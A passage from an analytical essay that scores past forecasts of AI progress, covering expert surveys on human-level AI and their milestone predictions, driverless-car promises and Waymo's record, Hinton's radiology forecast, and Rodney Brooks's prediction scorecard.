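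At the pace of the 2025 games, two hours would allow about 230 messages instead of eight. Judges could return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new and check whether it remembered. The ranking rule is also strict. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the people and ranked them at random, the computer would have only slightly better than an even chance of ranking high enough, so even a perfect imitator might need more than one attempt. The 2025 result makes Kurzweil's side of the bet look much stronger than it did in 2002, but no computer has won it for him yet.

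### What can be scored so far

Forecasts are easiest to score once their deadline has passed. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent" machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. None was built, and since Good gave it a probability above 50%, his Brier score is worse than 0.25.

Many of the years by which forecasters gave human-level AI a 10% chance have also passed, including 2018 for Legg, 2020 for the 2009 survey and 2024 for the most cited authors. By late 2026 no machine could do most human professions, many of which require physical work as well as language. Anyone who gave a 10% chance scores 0.01. This is a good score but almost no evidence of skill, because someone who thought human-level AI impossible would score a perfect 0.

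A forecaster should revise her estimate as years pass without HLMI. Suppose she held the combined medians of Müller and Bostrom's survey, 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040. A straight line between those dates gives about a 19% chance of HLMI by 2026. Since HLMI does not exist yet, her estimate for 2040 should fall from 50% to 38% if she has learned nothing else. But she has also learned a great deal about other things, such as how much language models can do, and most of that would push her estimate back up.

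Sandberg and Bostrom also asked their respondents how likely Watson was to win at *Jeopardy!* the following month. Watson won, so the median answer of 64.5% gets a Brier score of 0.126. This is better than the 0.25 for an answer of 50%, but it is only one prediction.

Another survey question was which milestone would be followed by human-level AI within five years. One respondent wrote "Turing test or whole brain emulation of a primate". If the 2025 experiment counts as passing the Turing test, that answer implies human-level AI by 2030.

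The third-grade milestone probably came ahead of schedule. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, quote a respondent who thought better language processing might achieve it "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". In 2019 a program from the Allen Institute for AI correctly answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York eighth-grade science exam. Language models have since done well on much harder exams. The respondent was right that AI could pass an exam long before it had a child's general abilities.

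The 2009 respondents were less perceptive about money. When asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, most thought it would make little difference, and several thought it would slow the field down by diverting researchers into fundraising and administration. They expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Technology companies have since spent more than $100 billion a year on AI, mostly on computing power, and abilities have improved quickly. We can't know what would have happened without the money, but the growth of training compute makes it hard to believe that the effect was small.

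Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience with 42% each. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Later progress came mainly from these last three, so respondents had considered the right methods but underestimated how important they would be. The first respondents answered only weeks after AlexNet's win in 2012.

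### Median dates now

The old medians look surprisingly similar to many recent ones:

| Forecasters | Asked | What must exist | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited AI authors | 2013 | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
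| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including a robotic one | 2032 |

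The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people forecast. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The years in the table are conditional on this happening. Without that condition, the 50% year would be later than 2050, because there is a 20% chance that it happens after 2100 or never.

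By July 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the easier event on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, and about 1,900 had forecast the harder one. The easier event includes a score of at least 90% on Winograd schemas, and the harder one includes a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a complicated model car. These requirements are much narrower than doing every job, which accounts for part of the nearly twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the experts. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, and may be more interested in rapid progress than a typical researcher.

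The median year has barely moved since 2013, but 2050 was 37 years away for the most cited authors surveyed then and 24 years away for the experts surveyed in 2026. The 2013 definition required a machine to match typical people in most professions, including physical work. The 2026 definition was stricter about the work it covered, requiring a machine to beat very good professionals in every such job, but it mostly left out physical work. We therefore can't tell from these surveys how much sooner researchers now expect the machine that Müller and Bostrom described.

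## The 2016 researcher survey and its ten-year milestones

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 also predicted when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, and many of those dates have passed. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited people who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015. Of the 1,634 authors they contacted, 352 replied, or about 21%. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on AI would not be more likely to respond. Those who replied had fewer citations and about two and a half fewer years in the field than those who did not, but neither citations nor experience predicted when people expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

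The 32 milestones ranged from folding laundry to proving theorems worth publishing. Each respondent received four at random, so only 24 to 52 people judged any one of them. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. To combine the answers, Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The combined estimate for HLMI was 45 years, slightly longer than the 40-year median among respondents who were asked for the number of years.

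The combined forecast gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of happening within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Among respondents who were asked for ten-year chances, the median answers for these 20 milestones add up to about ten. If those answers were well calibrated, we should expect about that many to have happened by then, rather than all 20.

### Twenty forecasts that came due

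Two people graded the whole list in 2023. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged the milestones as of that February. The blogger Scott Alexander graded them a few months later, with the help of judges, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The table combines their verdicts with some other evidence. Some tasks marked "Not reached by 2023" may have become feasible since.

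| Milestone | 50% year | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Reached, 2019 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals |
| Group photographs of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2026 or earlier | Reached, 2021 | Both reviewers agree |
| Write clean Python code for a simple algorithm | 2024 | Reached, 2021 | OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code |
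| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | Reached, 2022 | Both reviewers agree, though noise still causes errors |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | Reached, 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2023 | Reached, 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Reached, 2022 | ChatGPT |
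| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | Reached, 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | Reached, 2023 | Alexander says yes; Levermore said no in February 2023 |
| Translate most popular languages as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Unclear | Both said no in 2023, but language models have improved a lot since |
| Recognise a new object after seeing one photograph | 2025 | Unclear | Both said no in 2023; hard to test on models trained on huge numbers of pictures |
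| Read aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 2025 | Unclear | Copied voices now fool many ordinary listeners |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Disputed | Both said no, but DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 standard games in 2020 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | Attempted, not reached by 2023 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but took data directly from the game |
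| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Attempted, not reached by 2023 | Programs had lost to people in a regular contest |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | Attempted, not reached by 2023 | A robot at Berkeley took up to two minutes per garment in 2022 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Attempted, not reached by 2023 | Robots had managed only simple assemblies |
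| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | Attempted, success not shown | An Australian bank reversed job cuts in 2025 after trying a voice program |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning it only from subtitled films | 2026 | No direct attempt known | Developers usually train on other material as well |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | No direct attempt known | The usual test allows two hours |

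That makes nine milestones reached, or 13 if the three unclear cases and the disputed one also count. The respondents' ten-year probabilities imply about ten, which is reasonably close to both numbers, so as a group they judged the overall amount of progress well.

The other seven are not all clear misses. Nobody has directly attempted two of them, and respondents were forecasting only what would be feasible, so those two might still count as feasible. The same is true of Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. Mostly small academic teams have entered the contest, and a large company might have succeeded where they failed. The Angry Birds forecast was still bad, because respondents gave the task a 90% chance within six years and small teams were already trying.

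Alexander's short descriptions also make some tasks sound harder than they were. He writes that a machine had to beat "the best human Atari players", but under the survey's wording it only had to outperform professional game testers. He also writes that it had to fold laundry as well as "the best humans", when the survey's standard was the median employee of a clothing shop. Agent57 therefore has a good claim to have reached the Atari milestone as the survey worded it.

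### Early on language, late on laundry

Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The table supports this finding. The Python and essay milestones each came about three years before their 50% dates, and the milestones for answering two kinds of difficult question came about four years early. Laundry folding had a 50% date of 2022, but robots still could not do it in 2023.

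The contrast between language and physical tasks is real, but it rests on only two physical tasks among the 20, laundry and Lego. A third physical milestone, a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, had a combined 50% date of 2028, so that forecast is not due yet. Neither reviewer thought a robot could do it in 2023. Language tasks were not all early either. A telephone bank operator has to speak fluently, which turned out to be easier than using the bank's systems correctly and dealing with unusual requests.

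Some of the largest errors concerned mathematics. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students, by 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. The company reported this result itself, and the model was not working under contest conditions. Even so, the result met the milestone about 25 years early, because the milestone required only performance comparable to that of the best entrants.

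The research milestone was harder because a machine had to both think of and prove theorems good enough for top journals, routinely and without help. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2059. Language models have so far solved some open problems, which is not the same as routinely producing good theorems, but it makes 2059 look much too late.

Two milestones just outside the ten-year group also came early. Respondents expected that in 2028 programs would make a realistic video of a scene from a new angle, but both reviewers considered this done by 2023. The reviewers also agreed that a program could explain the moves in a computer game clearly to a layman about four years earlier than forecast.

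### What a Brier score of 0.21 is worth

Levermore used only the answers of people who had been asked for dates. When he wrote, about six and a half years had passed since the survey. He subtracted one year because the survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year. He then used the median answers to find each milestone's chance of being reached within five and a half years. If the 10% date had passed but the 50% date had not, he recorded 10% rather than estimating a value in between. He also recorded 10% for the few tasks whose 10% date was still to come. He ended up with 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%.

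By a rougher estimate that allowed for values in between, he concluded that the respondents had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then. He judged that ten had happened, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He then tested whether earlier or later dates would have scored better:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the respondents gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
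| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |

The score of 0.21 is a corrected figure, and a copy of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, still gives 0.19. Moving all the dates earlier or later makes the score worse, so the respondents were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall.

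Beating 0.25 was easy, however, because most of the milestones had not happened. Someone who expected nine of the 32 to happen, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. The comparison with the shuffled score also overstates the researchers' skill, because Levermore tried only one random order. The average over all possible orders would be about 0.27. So the respondents' dates contained only a little information about which tasks would come first.

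Levermore's rounding made the respondents' score worse. It treated the forecasts for six milestones that had happened as 10%, and these six account for about 70% of the total penalty. The survey gave each of them a 50% chance of happening within ten years, so many respondents would probably have given them more than a 10% chance within five and a half. Five of the six involve speech, text or code. Single judgments about whether a milestone was met also affect the score. If Levermore had agreed with Alexander that a program could write a good history essay, the score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.24.

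Levermore could not score the other half of the respondents, because their first date was still three years away. That date passed in 2026. If we count the 11 milestones that Alexander considered reached, add the Putnam competition, and treat the remaining 20 as missed, the median ten-year probabilities have a Brier score of 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Without the Putnam result, which respondents had given only a 5% chance, the score would be 0.22. If both the Putnam and research-mathematics milestones count, it is 0.27. The doubtful verdicts on translation, reading aloud and Atari do not affect the score, because the median forecast for each was exactly 50%.

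These scores are decent evidence that machine-learning researchers could judge roughly how much would change in a decade, but poor evidence that they could tell which abilities would arrive first. Levermore thought his result should make sceptics trust expert timelines only slightly more, partly because success over six years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty.

### The same questions six years later

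Alexander was at first more impressed than Levermore. He found the accuracy of the 2016 respondents "mind-boggling", because on his count six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six later, and most errors were small. His best example was the history essay, which the median respondent had predicted for 2023, the same year Alexander judged that AI had achieved it.

That success depended on which answers he used. He credited it to a panel of 352 experts, but only 42 of them judged the essay question, and about half of those were asked for a date. The others were asked for a probability, and gave a median chance of 25% that a machine could write such an essay within ten years. The forecast combining both groups was 2026, three years too late.

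Alexander lost much of his confidence when he looked at a later survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes it as a rerun of the first, with almost identical questions and authors from the same two conferences. Between June and August 2022, 738 people took part, and few of them had answered in 2016. The organisers kept all the old milestones, including those that machines had already reached. Respondents still gave them dates in the future:

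| Milestone | Reached, according to Alexander | 50% year given in 2016 | 50% year given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Grouping unfamiliar images | 2021 | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 |
| Simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explaining moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |

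The 2016 dates here are the medians that Alexander used, so some of them differ from the combined dates in the first table.

He counted nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. His list for 2016 includes two more, the video from a new angle and speech transcription, which he marked as not yet reached when he assessed the 2022 answers. Those two would bring the total to eleven.

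Respondents may have imagined a harder version of a task because they assumed nobody would ask about one that was already solved. Alexander tested this explanation with ChatGPT, which appeared less than four months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that it met five further milestones. No program had met these during the survey, so the explanation does not apply to them, yet respondents expected them to take between four and ten years. The correlation between the order in which respondents expected tasks to be achieved and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

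Some of this disagreement may be about standards. A researcher who had used ChatGPT could still deny that it answered factual questions "better than an expert", because it made things up. Pluribus won at a six-player table, while the World Series of Poker is a tournament with thousands of entrants. But the 2022 dates for simple code were poor forecasts under any reading of the questions.

Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds right for a task's difficulty, and would choose much the same one in any year. Suppose a fairly hard task always seems six years away, and a program does it in 2023. The people asked in 2016 will look accurate and those asked in 2022 will not, although both gave the same answer. If he is right, the 2016 group's success was partly luck. The data partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's predicted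 date moved three years later, halfway between no change, which fixed dates would produce, and the six-year shift that fixed waiting times would produce.

The next survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 of the 32 old milestones had earlier forecast dates than in 2022, and 11 had later ones. The average change was one year. Of 18 tasks compared with the 2016 results, 15 still had later dates than in 2016, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime.

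### Every task or every occupation

The largest inconsistency in these surveys concerns human-level AI. Some respondents were asked about HLMI, which covers every task. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second event should come no later than the first, or only slightly later. The answers were decades apart:

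| Survey | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The contradiction is even starker over a shorter period. AI Impacts reports that respondents in 2016 gave a median 10% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks within 20 years, but a median 0.01% chance for all occupations, a thousandfold difference.

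In the preprint of their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know the cause, but offer several possibilities. Respondents in the occupations group first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job that would be among the last to go. This may have made them think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or thought about when firms would actually replace their staff.

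Respondents were told to ignore adoption to prevent that last misunderstanding, but the mistake is still easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for decision-makers, explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have read the question that way, although it did not ask about deployment.

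In 2023, researchers still forecast HLMI sooner when asked for dates than when asked for probabilities. Their answers put a 50% chance of it 17 years away in the first case and 34 years away in the second. Grace and her colleagues do not know which form gives better forecasts, so they weight the two equally, giving the published figure of 24 years, or 2047. An article could therefore accurately quote the same survey as predicting human-level AI in 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

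The forecast date also depends on who replies. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citations made a comparable difference. By 2023, respondents from Asia expected HLMI only about 11 years earlier than the others did. Researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. In the 2023 survey, 44% thought their own view of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, although individual forecasts varied very widely.

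A quoted expert median therefore means little without the question that produced it, including what event it described and whether respondents gave dates or probabilities. Even a follow-up survey can change the definition of the event. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who recontacted some of the 2016 respondents. Their version of HLMI required machines to perform almost all economically relevant tasks, which is easier than performing every task, so the same date would suggest more pessimism in that survey than in the others.

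Comparisons between surveys with the same wording are more reliable. In 2022 the combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away. A year later even the group with the longer forecast put it 34 years away, and the forecast date for automating all occupations had moved 48 years earlier. Researchers who published at the two original conferences gave answers similar to those of the enlarged sample, so the new participants do not explain the change. There is good evidence that between 2022 and 2023 AI researchers came to expect human-level machines sooner, but much weaker evidence that they expected them in 2047.

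## Driverless cars, radiology and robots: forecasts that ran ahead

In 2016, researchers were predicting that machine-written essays and mathematics would arrive later than they did, while executives who had seen impressive demonstrations were promising driverless cars within a few years. In October 2015, a blind man had ridden alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not open a driverless service to the public in Austin until March 2025.

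### Promises from 2012 to 2019

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made the best-known early promise in September 2012, when California's governor signed the state's first law on autonomous cars. He said one could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people would experience them, according to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. Naughton (2012), in *Google's self-guided car isn't just about automobiles*, also reported that the aim was five years. But the Associated Press report of the same event, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012), said Brin predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. The five-year forecast was about three years too early, but the ten-year forecast was right, since people could pay for driverless rides in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco by 2022.

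Most car executives still thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away when Fortune (2015) reported that Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, had indicated about four years. Urmson's 12-year-old son would then be 16, and Urmson hoped he would never need a driver's licence. Ten months later, Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car, without a steering wheel or pedals, by 2021 (Durbin, 2016). Its chief executive, Mark Fields, promised mass production with "driver not required" (Gritzinger, 2016).

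Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave the most dates for driverless cars. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* lists several from 2017 to 2019, and CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* reports his boldest prediction, which he made to investors.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Brin | Ordinary people experience driverless cars within five years | First public service in October 2020, near Phoenix |
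| October 2015 | Urmson | A driverless car on sale in about four years | Missed; Google turned to taxis |
| August 2016 | Fields | Mass production within five years | Missed; Ford dropped the project in 2022 |
| February 2018 | Musk | A Tesla drives itself coast to coast within six months | Missed |
| April 2019 | Musk | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with staff on board |
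| June 2019 | Urmson, by then at another company | A few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years | Right |

In his second forecast, Urmson expected driverless cars in a handful of cities in five to ten years, but thought they would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* He had worked on the problem for longer by then, and this time he forecast how widespread the service would be as well as when it would first appear.

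Few others did as well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions by executives. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 had reached their deadlines and none had come true. He chose the predictions himself, and he does not count a car as driverless if it can ask remote staff for help.

### The service in late 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 markets in December 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Earlier that year the company reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton's (2026) *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in Herger's (2026) *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*,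 add up to more than 3,600 cars, a third of them in San Francisco. That total is about twice an estimate from August 2025.

Tesla is growing fast from a much smaller base. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Registrations do not show how many of these cars carry passengers, or how many have a Tesla employee on board.

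The most detailed figures come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million Waymo rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year before. But Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles that quarter without a passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter, so the business is less efficient than the ride numbers suggest.

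Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, or 6 per million miles, down from about 10 the quarter before. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, so this rate is not comparable with police statistics on human drivers. In a fairer comparison in 2025, Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The researchers have an interest in the result, but the difference is large and supports Brin's 2012 claim that such cars would be far safer than human drivers.

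The cars still have trouble in unusual conditions. In May 2026 floodwater washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled vehicles. In November California barred Waymo from its freeways. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone and that another tried the next day to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for customers everywhere, for the second time that year. Most of its markets are in warm southern states, and the most northerly is Denver.

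Waymo's staff also help cars remotely. Hubbard's figures include 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter, about one every 200 miles. Brooks had written that such help was believed to be necessary every few miles. The state's figure may leave out help given to moving cars, but it suggests the cars do much more by themselves than he thought.

### Why a good demonstration was far from a service

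If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, a ten-mile demonstration will go well 999 times out of 1,000. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that error rate, they would have made about 3,300 dangerous mistakes.

Even long test records can prove little. In 2012 Google reported 300,000 miles of self-driving without an accident, according to Chea. If accidents happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when

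*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

so 300,000 clean miles rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate worse than one accident per 100,000 miles. Human drivers do better than that, and Google's cars had trained people on board who could take over. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to deaths. Americans die on the roads about 1.09 times per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. At the current pace, Waymo's California cars would take about two years.

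Developers can fix common mistakes quickly because they see so many examples, but many situations are each very rare. In November 2025 a lorry was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside Brooks's house in San Francisco, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past the overhanging load. Brooks had to walk towards the car three times to make it back up before it turned round. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation.

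A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first sent staff a request to confirm. This had worked in smaller outages. That day the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals, requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

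Regulation added some delay. California's 2012 law required a licensed driver behind the wheel, and the state did not allow tests without one until 2018. But Texas has permitted driverless cars since 2017, eight years before Waymo began public service in Austin, so regulation was not the main obstacle.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped build AlexNet, told a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years ended in late 2026. His forecast was about what software would be able to do, but his advice also depended on what hospitals would then need.

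The claim about capability was partly right. In 2020 researchers at Google and elsewhere reported that their program read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. But programs often did worse outside the laboratory. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays were less accurate at other hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and probably used that to estimate the likelihood of pneumonia.

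The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms:

1. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is usual in Europe.
2. In the other group, a program first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The program also marked suspicious areas for them.

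With the program, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. The researchers reported in early 2026 that slightly fewer women in this group developed cancer between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. This is strong evidence that such software helps, but a radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test whether the program could work alone.

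Mammography is also one well-defined task among many. In September 2025 researchers in India tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult scans of many kinds. Specialists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% two months later, and newer models may do better. If "better than radiologists" means better across the whole range of scans, Hinton's five-year date was wrong.

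The advice about jobs was much worse. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a hospital group that uses hundreds of AI models, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would have been short of radiologists from 2021.

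Better software did not reduce the number of radiology jobs, partly because reading scans is only part of the work. In one study, radiologists spent about 36% of their time on it, and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans and talking to patients and other doctors. If software halved the time they spent reading, their total work would fall by 18%, and a 22% increase in demand would use up the time saved. Demand for scans has been rising for years. Hospitals have also adopted the software slowly. By mid-2025 the US regulator had authorised more than 900 AI products for radiology, but in a 2024 European survey only about half of radiologists used any.

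Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to read most scans together. His correction is fair as far as AI's capability is concerned, but it does not justify his advice to stop training radiologists, which was about the whole job.

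### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions about cars, AI, robots and spaceflight on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers considered him a pessimist. Eight years later, Brooks judged that the predictions had held up "pretty well", but that he had been a little too optimistic.

This is a good record, though his format made it easier to achieve. In his tables on cars and on AI and robotics, 28 of the 39 dates have the form "no earlier than" a given year, and another four are "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Such a prediction comes true even if the event never happens. Still, making these predictions was a real risk in 2018, when many executives were promising that the same things would happen within three years.

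In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks judged seven more of his predictions before their deadlines, all in his favour except perhaps one about space tourism. That left 19 still to be judged, none of them due before 2030. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 major US cities before 2028. He had expected Waymo to be in ten cities at the end of 2026. It reached 15 markets, but still looks unlikely to more than triple that number in 2027.

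His clearest miss also concerns Waymo. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He has admitted that Waymo offered a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that, but he does not accept that he was wrong, because people help the cars remotely and Waymo sometimes chooses a different stopping point. But when he judged the 50-city prediction, he agreed to count services with remote helpers, and by that standard he was wrong about 2032. He may also have dismissed Tesla too soon when he wrote in January that it was not on a path to becoming a real service.

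He was lucky on language models, as he says himself. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would have published papers about it by 2018. He counts language models as that next big thing because ChatGPT became famous in 2023 and the key paper dates from June 2017. But in 2018 he had no idea it would be language models, and as late as January 2023 he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI. Language models are also deep neural networks, so on a strict reading nothing "beyond deep learning" has arrived.

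Brooks also marks himself down for expecting a conversational program that remembers long-term context to be in general use by 2025. He wrote in January 2026 that he had been too optimistic, because language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. That verdict is harsh, because ChatGPT has been able since 2024 to save notes about earlier conversations and use them later. But this mechanism is added around the model, and Brooks wants something closer to a person's memory of events.

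### What robots can do in 2026

Robot vacuum cleaners find their way around a house well but can't climb a step. Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could handle an ordinary cluttered home with stairs. He said companies film their humanoid robots on sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. No one had shown a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door, or one that could reliably help an elderly person out of bed. He had considered both possible by 2028.

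His January scorecard lists many problems with humanoids. They mostly pinch objects slowly between two fingers, run for only minutes on a battery, and are dangerous to stand near because they may fall. The dances and somersaults in videos are routines practised for one particular floor. When companies demonstrate robots handling objects live, someone is usually controlling them remotely.

Brooks has run companies that make other kinds of robot, so he is not a neutral judge. He goes too far when he writes that humanoids have not shown any practical work. Agility Robotics reported in late 2025 that its humanoids had moved more than 100,000 containers in a warehouse in Georgia. Figure, another humanoid maker, reported that its robots had loaded over 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory. Both counts come from the companies themselves, and each covers a single repetitive job. In April 2025 the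 company Physical Intelligence showed a robot on wheels tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses it had never been in, though slowly and with mistakes.

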